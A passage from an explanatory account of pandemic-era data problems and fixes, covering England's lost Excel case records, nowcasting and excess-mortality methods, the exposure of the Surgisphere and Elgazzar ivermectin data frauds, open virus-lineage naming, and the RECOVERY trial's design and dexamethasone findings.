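The numbers were correct in all of these cases, but in the autumn of 2020 England published case counts that were too low. Laboratories sent test results to Public Health England in files that passed through Excel spreadsheets. As testing expanded, some files exceeded the maximum size, and the automated process dropped the excess without alerting anyone. Overnight on Friday 2 October, staff discovered that 15,841 positive results from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the public count. Three-quarters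 of them were from the last three days of that period, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020).

The agency added the cases to its totals for 3 and 4 October. A note on the official dashboard warned that the figures for those days were "artificially high", the Strathspey Herald reported in *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*. The note kept careful readers from mistaking the correction for an outbreak. But the same files also fed the contact tracing system, whose staff phoned infected people to ask whom they had met. Although the patients had received their results as usual, many of their contacts did not know that they should stay at home.

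Researchers disagree about how much harm this caused. Thiemo Fetzer of the University of Warwick and Thomas Graeber of Harvard Business School treated the failure as a natural experiment, because chance had determined which areas had the most cases missing from the data. Infections and deaths later rose faster in the areas with more missing cases. Their most conservative estimate, given in their *Non-Technical Summary*, is more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. They released a preprint in November 2020, and a journal published a version in 2021.

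In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) followed individual people instead of areas. They matched 98% of the lost cases to contact tracing records, traced two further rounds of contacts, and compared them with the contacts of 43,742 people whose results had arrived normally in the same week. Tracing of the lost cases finished three days later on average. Yet the contacts in the two groups were about equally likely to go to hospital, and deaths were too rare to reveal a difference. The delayed group did have a higher infection rate among people whom the patients' contacts had met outside their own households, at 7.9% compared with 5.9%.

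Among 1,388 people, that difference of two percentage points amounts to about 28 extra infections. Many contacts went unrecorded, and infections multiply over several weeks, but 28 would have to grow more than 4,000-fold to reach 125,000. Findlater's team also objected that the economists had identified the affected cases using tests taken from 20 to 27 September, a period that only partly overlaps with that of the lost results. Infections were already rising fast in some regions, so a comparison of areas could mistakenly attribute some of that growth to the spreadsheet error.

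The individual records are the stronger evidence, and the figure of 125,000 is probably much too high. But some of Findlater's team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England, so they were judging a failure by their employer's predecessor. Outsiders must apply for access to the team's records, while Fetzer and Graeber posted the files needed to repeat their analysis. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, included one natural experiment on the tracing failure. It rated the study's quality as high and its result as "not suggestive" of an effect, but judged the evidence on contact tracing as a whole inconclusive.

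### Estimating today's deaths

Statisticians can correct for late reports by nowcasting, or estimating the current number of events from the reports received so far. Suppose a health agency knows from past records that hospitals report 25% of deaths within one day, 70% within three days and 90% within seven. (The numbers in this example are invented, but the delays are similar to England's in 2020.) So far, hospitals have reported 90 deaths that occurred seven days ago, 63 from three days ago and 21 from yesterday. On a chart by date of death, the epidemic seems to be collapsing.

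The agency corrects each figure by dividing the number of reported deaths, *r*, by the share usually reported by that point, *q*. Yesterday's estimate is 21/0.25 = 84 deaths. If each death independently has the same chance of being reported by then, the standard error is about √(*r*(1 − *q*))/*q*, which for yesterday is √(21 × 0.75)/0.25, or about 16. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

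| Day of death | Reported so far | Usual share reported | Estimated deaths | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days ago | 90 | 90% | 100 | 93–107 |
| Three days ago | 63 | 70% | 90 | 78–102 |
| Yesterday | 21 | 25% | 84 | 53–115 |

Hospitals have reported almost nothing for today, so the agency has to estimate today's deaths by extending the trend. The estimates fall by two to three deaths a day, which puts today's number at about 82. If daily deaths vary randomly around a straight line, the range is roughly 47 to 117. The agency can therefore dismiss the apparent collapse, but it cannot yet be sure that deaths are falling at all.

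The method fails if the usual share does not apply. Seaman's team gives an example. By 29 June 2020, hospitals and other sources had reported nine deaths for 27 June among people aged 75 and over. Reports of about 60% of deaths in this age group normally arrived within two days, so the simple estimate is 9/0.60 = 15, and the formula above would give a range of about 9 to 21. But 27 June was a Saturday, and by that summer very few reports arrived on Sundays and Mondays. The estimates for the preceding days were also all above 60, and deaths were unlikely to fall that far in one day.

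The team's full model allowed for the day of the week, gradual changes in the delay and unusually slow reporting days. It also assumed that the underlying number of deaths changes smoothly. It estimated 63 deaths for 27 June, with a range of about 45 to 90, so by that estimate only 14% of the deaths had been reported. Six weeks later the true numbers were known, and they fell inside the 95% ranges for 19 of the latest 21 days. The team repeated the exercise every five days until the end of March 2021. For England as a whole, the ranges contained the true number at least 88% of the time in every age group, though slightly less often than they should have for the oldest.

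Nowcasting requires a record of what was known on each past day. Altmejd and colleagues could calculate Sweden's delays because they had downloaded the agency's figures every day since the start of the pandemic. If a dashboard's owners overwrite yesterday's file with today's, nobody can work out how late the reports usually are. The same calculation is possible for the AI Incident Database where it prints entry dates. Delays also limit what any model can do. In the data that Altmejd's team used, 25% of UK deaths appeared in the first two days of reporting but only 7% of Swedish ones, so a sudden rise would be harder to detect in Sweden.

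### Deaths above the expected number

Excess mortality avoids the problem of testing by counting deaths from all causes. It is the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected in normal times:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Dividing the result by the expected deaths gives a percentage, which makes countries of different sizes easier to compare. The count includes infected people who died without being tested, and nobody has to decide whether a patient died from the virus or merely with it.

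Sweden recorded 98,124 deaths in 2020. The expected number of deaths, or baseline, is an estimate of how many people would have died without the pandemic, and it can be calculated in several reasonable ways. Sweden's annual deaths from 2015 to 2019 were 90,907, 90,982, 91,972, 92,185 and 88,766.

| Baseline for 2020 | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Excess as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–2019 | 90,962 | 7,162 | 7.9% |
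| Straight-line trend through 2015–2019 | 90,039 | 8,085 | 9.0% |
| 2019 alone | 88,766 | 9,358 | 10.5% |

Everyone agrees on how many people died, but the highest estimate is 31% above the lowest, mainly because unusually few Swedes died in 2019. Critics of Sweden's relatively light restrictions can choose 2019 as the baseline, while defenders can choose the average. A single year is hard to justify as a baseline because one mild winter can distort it. The average and the trend are both defensible, although neither allows properly for a growing and ageing population. A statistical agency can avoid the temptation to choose a convenient baseline by fixing it before the deaths occur.

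Measuring excess mortality also depends on prompt registration of deaths. When nothing interrupted their work, officials in South Africa had recorded about 80% of a week's natural deaths by the following Monday. *Rapid mortality surveillance using a national population register to monitor excess deaths* explains that they adjusted the total to account for the rest, and adjusted it further when a public holiday or an infection closed an office. The measure is of little use in countries that register few deaths, and it does not identify the cause of a death. It rises when someone dies because a hospital postponed an operation, and falls when a lockdown prevents a fatal road accident.

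### The same data, opposite conclusions

Open data also allowed people who rejected the official response to make their own charts. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 500,000 tweets about pandemic charts from January to July 2020, along with more than 41,000 images. They used software to group the images by type and the users by who they replied to or retweeted. The fourth largest group of users had over 2,500 members, most of whom thought the danger was exaggerated. The researchers called this group "anti-mask", although its members also objected to school closures and lockdowns.

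This group shared 1,799 charts, the second most among the six largest groups, and used more line and area charts than any other. Its charts looked much like those of newspapers and health departments. Many compared early death forecasts with the lower number of deaths that followed, or COVID-19 with flu. The software placed the COVID Tracking Project's Twitter account in this group because of how users interacted with it. Some of those users mocked the project as mainstream misinformation.

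To learn how people reached these conclusions, the researchers also followed five Facebook groups, each with 10,000 to 300,000 followers, until September 2020. Members taught one another to download official data, corrected each other's charts and argued over whether to show deaths per head or in total. They complained that case counts rose with testing, that states defined their categories differently and that excess deaths might come from lockdowns instead of the virus. Lee and colleagues conclude that more data, clearer charts or better education would not necessarily have changed members' minds, because the two sides disagreed about whose interpretation to trust.

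The study shows that sceptics used the same tools as officials, but it did not test whether their analyses were equally good. The software sorted charts by appearance, and a well-drawn chart can still compare a completed flu season with the first months of a new epidemic. Five Facebook groups are also too few to represent everyone who opposed restrictions. Still, several of the sceptics' complaints accurately described the data. The error was to treat a flaw in the case counts as evidence that the virus was harmless, when excess mortality, which does not depend on testing, was high in many countries.

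Some of the disagreement was about how bad it is to impose restrictions needlessly, which dashboard data could not settle. Many protesters argued that a disease that seriously harmed a minority should not restrict everyone else. They considered needless restrictions worse than others did, so they demanded stronger evidence before they would accept one.

Hostile readers sometimes found real mistakes. In the summer of 2020, a group of mayors, school board members and city councillors in Texas discovered that a backlog of unaudited tests was distorting the state's figures. One councillor put the backlog at more than a million records. State officials brought in a forensic data team to investigate.

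## Outsiders who checked the data: Surgisphere, ivermectin and virus lineages

The Texas councillors questioned figures they had no part in compiling. Other outsiders, many of them unpaid, exposed problems in two influential drug studies and spotted new variants of the virus. They could establish more when they could get more of the underlying data.

### A study of 96,000 patients

On 22 May 2020 The Lancet published a peer-reviewed study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The four authors reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and found about 30% more deaths among those who took the drugs. The patient records came from Surgisphere, a small US company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the authors.

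Regulators reacted within hours. James Watson, a statistician at the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Bangkok, was working on COPCOV, a trial of whether the drugs could protect 40,000 health workers from infection. COPCOV had started only the day before, according to Pharmacy Business. In Menzies' interview *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, Watson recalled that an email ordering the investigators to suspend the trial arrived a few hours after the study came out. The British medicines regulator also told PRINCIPLE, a trial for patients outside hospital, to stop recruiting people to take hydroxychloroquine, Pulse reported. On 25 May the World Health Organization announced a pause in the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial, which involved over 400 hospitals in 35 countries. Two days later, France stopped allowing hospital doctors to prescribe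 the drug for severe cases.

Britain's RECOVERY trial kept going because it had its own data with which to answer the regulator. An independent committee looked at the results so far, which the investigators could not see, and found no convincing reason to stop. By 24 May the regulator had agreed, according to RECOVERY's (2020) letter to the trial's doctors.

### How the numbers gave way

Watson's team first objected to the statistics. Doctors often gave hydroxychloroquine as a last resort, so the patients who received it may already have been sicker, and the study had adjusted poorly for this. Watson sent these concerns to Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who posted them on his widely read blog.

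A reader then noticed a problem with the Australian data. The study included 73 deaths among 609 patients in five Australian hospitals, but the whole country had recorded only about 70 deaths by 21 April, when the study ended, and those were spread across many hospitals and nursing homes. Middleton (2020), in *Week in review*, recounts that Australian journalists found the same conflict by comparing the study with the Johns Hopkins data. Joshua Davis, the head of Australia's society for infectious diseases, asked the big hospitals whether they had supplied records, and none had heard of Surgisphere.

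Watson and his colleagues set out ten concerns in an open letter to the authors and The Lancet's editor, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). Some were about missing information. The authors had named no hospitals or countries, shared no data or code and had no ethics review. Other concerns were about numbers that seemed impossible or very unlikely:

- Surgisphere's hospitals would have treated nearly 25% of all African COVID-19 cases and recorded 40% of the continent's deaths, with heart monitoring that few African hospitals could provide.
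- Average doses of hydroxychloroquine were 100 mg above the US regulator's recommendation, although 66% of the data came from North America.
- Patients on different continents were suspiciously alike. Between 38% and 41% had received antiviral drugs on every continent.
- The estimate for Australia was so precise that it would have needed about twice as many deaths as the authors reported.

The Lancet published a correction on 29 May. It reclassified one hospital from Australia to Asia, which cut the number of Australian patients from 609 to 63, and replaced a table in the appendix. The authors said that their findings had not changed. Watson told The BMJ that the correction dealt with only one of the ten concerns (*Covid-19*, 2020). By 2 June the letter had 146 signatories, and the number later reached 201, according to *Open Letter NEJM*, a second letter about another Surgisphere paper.

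The correction also shows how a clever outsider can be reassured too easily. One of Gelman's readers had compared the variation between continents with what chance would produce, and suggested that the authors had printed adjusted figures as if they were raw. This convinced the reader that at least nobody had made up the data. The authors gave much the same explanation for the table they replaced. It was a reasonable explanation for one oddity, but it couldn't show that the patients existed.

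Meanwhile, The Guardian investigated Surgisphere and found that its employees had little or no background in science or data, according to Axios' *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns* (2020). Surgisphere replied that its agreements with hospitals prevented it from naming them or sharing patient records. Desai's three co-authors commissioned an independent audit, and on 2 June the journal attached a formal warning to the paper, as CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* reported.

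The audit failed because Surgisphere refused to give the auditors its client contracts and the full dataset. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could no longer vouch for the data. The Lancet retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it.

The New England Journal of Medicine also retracted its Surgisphere paper, which included about 700 patients admitted to seven British hospitals by 15 March 2020. Most British cases were then in London, where no borough had recorded more than 100 positive tests.

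Nobody outside the company ever saw the patient records. The paper was retracted because the company refused to share them, without direct proof that they were false. The critics had not shown that the drug was safe or useful, but they had removed a bad reason to stop the randomised trials, which later found that it did not help patients in hospital.

The Solidarity trial resumed on 3 June, a day before the retraction, after its safety board had reviewed the data. Some of the damage was harder to undo. Ruanne Barnabas of the University of Washington, who was testing whether the drug prevented illness after exposure, told CIDRAP that recruitment fell with every news story and that some participants had withdrawn because relatives or friends were worried.

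An earlier Surgisphere preprint received less scrutiny and probably had more influence on patients. In April 2020, Desai and colleagues reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who received ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not receive it, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. Readers downloaded the preprint more than 15,000 times in two months. In *Beyond the Curve*, Lurie writes that it became part of Peru's case for officially recommending ivermectin. Peru later withdrew the advice, but interest in the drug kept growing.

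### The password was 1234

On 13 November 2020, six Egyptian researchers led by Ahmed Elgazzar posted a preprint on Research Square describing a trial with 600 participants in which ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. About 30 papers cited it within eight months, and it became a large part of the case for the drug. South Africa's health department had warned in January 2021 that the preprint left out important details, but nobody had publicly examined its data.

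The Medical Republic's *The watchdogs were asleep on the job* describes how Jack Lawrence, a British master's student, noticed that the preprint's introduction seemed to come from other people's work. The authors had apparently swapped in synonyms to hide the copying. In one sentence, "severe acute respiratory syndrome", part of the virus's official name, had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".

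The preprint also linked to a data file. Lawrence had to pay for a subscription to download it, and he guessed the password, which was 1234. He sent the file to Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in published numbers. Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, had independently started looking at the same paper.

Brown (2021), in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, found long runs of identical entries. In the two control groups of hospital patients, of 100 people each, about 79 records were near copies of others. The copies repeated the misspelling "coguh", but small differences between them made accidental copying an unlikely explanation. The dataset also recorded one patient as leaving hospital on 31 June, a date that does not exist.

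The death records also looked unreliable. Lawrence's own account, Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, describes four men aged 51 with almost the same initials, all diagnosed on 22 May and dead on 29 May. Duplicates made up around half of the recorded deaths, and almost half of the deaths came before the trial's stated start on 8 June. The preprint reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate illness who did not receive ivermectin, but the file contained none in that group.

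Sheldrick looked at the final digits of a blood measurement called ferritin. In a precise measurement, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, so about 40 of the 400 values should end in 3, but only three did. If the digits were independent and equally likely, the chance of finding three or fewer would be roughly one in 130 trillion. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others.

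Another check needed only the preprint. The authors reported that one group of patients stayed in hospital for 18 days on average, with a shortest stay of 9 days and a longest of 25. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, can then be at most

√((25 − 18) × (18 − 9)) = √63 ≈ 7.9 days,

and it reaches that limit only if every patient stayed for exactly 9 or exactly 25 days. The authors gave it as 8. Brown therefore published a chart in which almost everyone stayed for one of those two lengths of time. A reader, Anatoly Lubarsky, pointed out that 8 could be a rounded 7.5, which allows a less extreme pattern. Brown agreed and added a dated correction the next day, naming Lubarsky. The pattern was still strange, but this check had become weaker evidence than it first seemed.

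Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, a day after Lawrence contacted the company, and cited only "ethical concerns". Brown put the withdrawn versions, an unlocked copy of the data and his analysis code online so that others could repeat the work. He concluded that someone had probably manipulated the file extensively by hand. The authors had not replied to Lawrence's questions by the time he published. He left open the possibility of an innocent explanation, but either way the file could not support the preprint's results.

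### One trial in a pool of many

Elgazzar's results had spread through meta-analyses. Andrew Hill, a respected HIV researcher, combined several ivermectin trials and in early 2021 presented results showing an 83% lower risk of death. The journal Open Forum Infectious Diseases later published a version with more studies and a 56% reduction. The journal's editor, Paul Sax, wrote in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that Hill had been in direct contact with the researchers behind the largest trial, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound.

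Hill offered to retract the paper as soon as the news broke and wrote a new one that separated the trials by quality. The results below are risk ratios, which divide the risk of death with ivermectin by the risk without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Evidence on deaths | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's first analysis, early 2021 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.35 |
| The potentially fraudulent trial alone | 0.08 | 0.02–0.35 |
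| Trials with a low risk of bias, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.56–1.66 |
| Hospital patients, 2026 | 0.94 | 0.74–1.20 |
| Outpatients, 2026 | 0.88 | 0.55–1.42 |

The second and third rows come from Hill and colleagues' *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022). A standard meta-analysis weights each trial by its precision. Combining only the figures in those two rows this way gives a risk ratio of about 0.70. One bad trial would have turned an apparent 4% reduction in deaths into one of 30%, and the calculation would not have revealed the problem. But the suspect trial only partly explains the early enthusiasm. When Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an Australian epidemiologist, removed it from two other meta-analyses, the benefit shrank considerably but disappeared only after he also removed another poor study.

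Lawrence, Meyerowitz-Katz, Brown, Sheldrick and James Heathers then proposed in *Nature Medicine* that researchers should leave a trial out of a meta-analysis unless they can examine an anonymous record for each patient (Scimex, *Flaws in ivermectin data suggest COVID-19 meta-analyses need rethinking*). Researchers usually work from the averages and totals in the published paper, which would not have revealed Elgazzar's copied records.

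The obvious objection to the rule is privacy, which Surgisphere cited when it refused to give its auditors the data. The five checkers replied that researchers can solve the problem by planning early in a trial for anonymous data, according to Medical Xpress (2021). That works for new trials, but the rule would also exclude honest older trials whose patients never agreed to share their records. A careful forger could still invent convincing records, although forging hundreds that are consistent is much harder than forging a table of averages. The rule would also have stopped Hill from relying on assurances.

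The checkers' paper had some effect on journals. In February 2022 the American Journal of Therapeutics cited it in formal warnings on two more ivermectin meta-analyses, as Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) reported. Pierre Kory, a physician who had promoted the drug to a US Senate committee, wrote one of the meta-analyses with colleagues.

Researchers have not generally adopted the stricter rule. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined the published results of 40 randomised trials with 23,243 participants, including eight that it rated as having a high risk of bias. It found no clear effect on deaths, and leaving out those eight trials barely changed the result. By then there were enough large, well-run trials to outweigh the bad ones. Checking individual records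 would have been most valuable in early 2021, when there were too few good trials to do this.

### Naming the branches of the virus

Virologists organised open analysis more deliberately, starting with the virus's genome. Yong-Zhen Zhang's team in Shanghai had sequenced it by 5 January 2020. On 11 January, Shanghai time, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the sequence for them on an open discussion site for virologists. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the following day. By 13 January, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna had used the sequence to finalise a vaccine's design.

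Laboratories then needed somewhere to share the genomes of later samples. Most chose GISAID, a database that scientists had set up for influenza in 2008. Access is free, but users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and agree not to republish it. These conditions reassured laboratories in poorer countries, which feared that laboratories in richer countries would publish findings from their data before they could. By 2023 GISAID held more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

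The same conditions also gave GISAID power over its users, who need its permission to check a claim against its data. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to put their sequences in databases without such restrictions. A more serious dispute began in March 2023, when the French biologist Florence Débarre noticed genetic data on GISAID from swabs that Chinese researchers had taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan in early 2020. She and her colleagues found raccoon dog DNA in samples that had tested positive for the virus. This fitted the theory that animals had brought the virus to the market, though it could not prove that any of them had been infected. After the group contacted the Chinese team, the data were no longer visible on GISAID. GISAID accused Débarre's group of breaking its rules and suspended their access.

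Genomes are useful for tracking an epidemic only if scientists agree on what to call the virus's branches. In 2020 Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues proposed the Pango system, which names each branch, or lineage, after its parent. B.1.1.529, for example, is the 529th named branch of B.1.1. Under their original rules, a new lineage needed at least five nearly complete genomes that shared a mutation and grouped together on the virus's family tree.

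Anyone could propose a new lineage on GitHub. Each proposal listed the lineage's mutations, its sequences and the places where it had turned up. Other users could point out errors, such as false mutations introduced by a laboratory's equipment, and a small committee of specialists accepted or rejected the proposal. The discussion stayed online either way. Some of the most active contributors, including a schoolteacher in Indiana, did not work in virology.

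On 23 November 2021 Tom Peacock, a virologist at Imperial College London, proposed a lineage based on a few genomes from southern Africa and Hong Kong. It had unusually many mutations in the spike protein. The committee accepted it as B.1.1.529, and on 26 November the World Health Organization named it Omicron. The laboratories in Botswana and South Africa had done the essential work by sequencing the samples and quickly sharing the results, which specialists around the world could then see through the open system.

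The process also helped with false alarms. In January 2022, a laboratory in Cyprus uploaded genomes that seemed to combine Omicron with the earlier Delta variant, and newspapers around the world reported on "Deltacron". Within days, outside virologists examined the sequences and concluded that laboratory contamination was the likely cause. The supposed variant never received a Pango name.

### What a useful crowd needs

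Online analysis also misled people about ivermectin. A running meta-analysis added studies as they appeared and reported that the drug reduced deaths by 76%, based on 7,267 people. The American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group, repeated the figures in *Who's Afraid of Ivermectin?* and argued that they far exceeded the evidence for several recommended treatments, including dexamethasone. Adding studies makes this kind of estimate look more precise, but it cannot correct a fault that many of the studies share. The randomised trials in Wang's review make an effect near that size unlikely.

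Qualifications were a poor guide to which outsiders to trust. Lawrence was a student. Li-Meng Yan, who had a medical degree and a doctorate, promoted the theory that the coronavirus came from a Chinese laboratory with links to the Communist Party. She claimed to have evidence that the theory of an animal origin was a "smokescreen". Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cloaked Science* calls these claims unfounded and notes that her scientific background set her apart from others who made similar claims.

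Readers could check Lawrence's and Brown's findings themselves by opening the same file and running the same code. Surgisphere's critics did not have the study's data. They compared the study with death counts from other sources, but could only raise suspicions until the company refused the audit. People who use AI models are in a similar position when they notice a fault, because they can see the output but not the training or the logs.

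A public record of the argument also made errors easier to correct. Lubarsky could correct Brown because Brown had explained each step, and later readers could see which claim had changed. Pango proposals likewise left a public record of the reasoning. By contrast, the assurances Hill repeatedly received about the largest ivermectin trial came in private correspondence, so nobody else could test them.

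Someone also had to be able to act on what the outsiders found. The Pango committee could reject a proposal, and Research Square could withdraw a preprint overnight. The Lancet could also withdraw a paper, but it initially accepted the authors' correction, and Watson organised the open letter because he thought the journal was not taking the problem seriously enough. An expert judge is therefore most useful with no stake in the original decision, and a journal that has just published a paper has an obvious stake.

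Even with all of this in place, volunteers choose what they check. The Lancet study stopped trials run by people who had the skills and motive to scrutinize it, and they began within days. Elgazzar's preprint did not threaten the work of any such group. A link to its data was posted on 28 December 2020, but more than six months passed before anyone published an analysis of the file.

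## Methods settled in advance: the RECOVERY trial and rapid weather attribution

The volunteers who exposed the Surgisphere and ivermectin studies could start checking them only after the results were public. Researchers can prevent some errors earlier by using an advance protocol. This is a method they decide on before the event they will apply it to, and submit for review beforehand where possible. During the pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial used one to test drugs on hospital patients. A group of climate scientists uses another to estimate, within days or weeks, how much global warming contributed to a heatwave, flood or drought.

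### From draft to first patient in ten days

RECOVERY's investigators at the University of Oxford began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, four days before the national lockdown. These dates come from *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the independent committee that monitored the trial's data. After about two months, 10,000 patients had joined, according to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*.

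Earlier outbreaks prompted some of this preparation. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, hardly any treatment trials started in time to help patients, and researchers afterwards designed trials that could switch to a new disease. One of these, REMAP-CAP, was already enrolling patients with severe pneumonia before COVID-19 appeared. Such trials had been hard to promote. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* quotes researchers who recalled that there was little sense of urgency about pandemics in those years and that the payments to hospitals could hardly compete with those from other studies.

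The RECOVERY investigators borrowed much of the trial's design from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that ISIS-2 succeeded largely because it gave hospital staff so little extra work that they could enrol patients during ordinary care. Britain also had a publicly funded clinical research network, which supported RECOVERY across 177 hospital organisations. A government advisory group on new respiratory viruses chose which drugs to test first.

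### One control group for four drugs

Doctors could enrol any hospital patient with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, unless they thought the patient's medical history made taking part too risky. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that the patient or a legal representative gave written consent. The trial randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of four treatments: the steroid dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, the antibiotic azithromycin, or a pair of HIV drugs. Random assignment meant that only chance could make one group sicker than another at the start. There was no placebo, so doctors knew who was receiving what. This could have influenced a doctor's decision to put a patient on a ventilator, but it is less of a problem for the main outcome, death within 28 days.

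Staff filled in a single follow-up form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days. The trial team later added information from more than 25 sets of routine health records, which also covered patients who had moved to another hospital. This approach kept the workload manageable in January 2021, when more than 500 patients a day were joining the trial.

For every patient on a given drug, two received usual care alone, because all four drugs shared this comparison group. Suppose a trial has *N* patients, with *n* on each of four drugs and *rn* on usual care, so that *N* = (4 + *r*)*n*. If every patient is eligible for every drug, the variance of each comparison is proportional to

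1/*n* + 1/(*rn*) = (4 + *r*)(1 + 1/*r*)/*N*.

This variance is smallest at *r* = 2, where it equals 9/*N*. Four separate trials that divided the same patients equally, each with its own comparison group, would have *N*/8 patients in every group and a variance of 16/*N*, so they would need nearly 1.8 times as many patients to be equally precise. But in the shared design, the four drugs competed for patients, so from April 2020 the investigators assigned most new treatments in a separate random draw, which allowed one patient to help test several.

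Only the monitoring committee and its statisticians could see how patients on each drug were doing. They met every two weeks at first, and each check increased the risk that a useless drug would appear effective by chance. The committee therefore decided not to stop early for a benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. At any single check, a useless drug had less than a 1 in 700 chance of looking that good. The committee calculated that even twenty checks per drug would barely raise the overall risk of a false positive.

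The investigators did not fix the number of patients at the start. They initially wanted "as many as possible" and set a target only in mid-May, when the death rate across all participants was about 25%. They aimed for 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a reduction in deaths of about one-fifth. They knew only the combined death rate, not the rate for each treatment, so they could not choose a target to suit a favourable result.

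### Fewer deaths with dexamethasone

By 28 May, the committee could see 14% fewer deaths among patients on dexamethasone. In the same data, the drug appeared to harm patients who did not need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete follow-up before anyone announced a result. The investigators stopped enrolling patients in the dexamethasone arm on 8 June and announced the findings on 16 June.

Of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, 482 (22.9%) died within 28 days, compared with 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) on usual care. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* gives a rate ratio of 0.83, comparing how fast deaths occurred in the two groups. The ranges for the subgroups come from *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*, and the share of patients in each subgroup comes from *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*.

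| Patients at the start | Share of patients | Ratio of deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 |
| On a ventilator | 16% | 0.64 | 0.51–0.81 |
| Receiving oxygen only | 60% | 0.82 | 0.72–0.94 |
| Receiving neither | 24% | No reduction | – |

The effect looks smaller in the raw percentages. Dividing 22.9 by 25.7 gives 0.89, with a 95% range of about 0.81 to 0.98. The trial's figure of 0.83 is adjusted for age, because the patients on dexamethasone happened to be about a year older on average. The investigators disclosed in their journal article that they added this adjustment to their analysis plan after noticing the imbalance. The change was sensible because age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19. Still, the size of the overall benefit depends partly on a decision that was not in the original plan, although the benefit for patients on ventilators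 is too large to depend on it.

### Why 100 patients were not enough

Most hospitals that tested drugs on their own could not have found this effect. Suppose one hospital assigns 50 patients to dexamethasone and 50 to usual care, with the same risks of death as in RECOVERY. It should expect about 11.5 deaths with the drug and 12.9 without, a difference of 1.4. The standard error of that difference is

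√(50 × 0.229 × 0.771 + 50 × 0.257 × 0.743) ≈ 4.3 deaths.

By the usual convention, the result is statistically significant only if the groups differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, or 8.4 deaths. That would happen about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for a drug with no effect. In nearly one in five of those cases, dexamethasone would appear to increase deaths. A 90% chance of detecting the true difference would require about 4,900 patients in each group.

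The results of real trials were much as this calculation predicts. The Brazilian CoDEX trial gave dexamethasone to 151 of its 299 intensive care patients. They averaged 6.6 days out of 28 alive and off a ventilator, compared with 4.0 for the other patients, but the difference in deaths was not significant, according to *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19*. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that six randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, and that the benefit in a meta-analysis depended strongly on RECOVERY.

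Hydroxychloroquine attracted far more of these small trials. About 10,000 patients had enrolled in 26 randomised trials of the drug by 2021. RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial accounted for about two-thirds of those patients, which left an average of roughly 140 for each of the other 24 trials. Researchers can pool small trials afterwards, but the trials often use different doses and measure different outcomes, and some are never published. Patients in the small trials took the same risks as those in RECOVERY but contributed much less to the answer.

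RECOVERY settled the question for hospital patients in eleven weeks. By 13 May, its committee had data on 1,387 people assigned to hydroxychloroquine, who were dying slightly more often than those on usual care. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so the committee let the trial continue. When the British regulator pressed for a halt because of the Surgisphere paper, Sandercock and the rest of the committee refused to show the regulator the deaths in each group, because a leak of incomplete results could have ended the trial early. On 4 June the committee judged that the data ruled out even a modest benefit, and the investigators announced this the next day. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised emergency use of the drug in March, withdrew the authorisation on 15 June.

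This account comes from the committee, which had an interest in defending its refusal to stop the trial. But stopping in May would have left doctors with an inconclusive trial and a study that its authors were about to retract.

### From announcement to guideline

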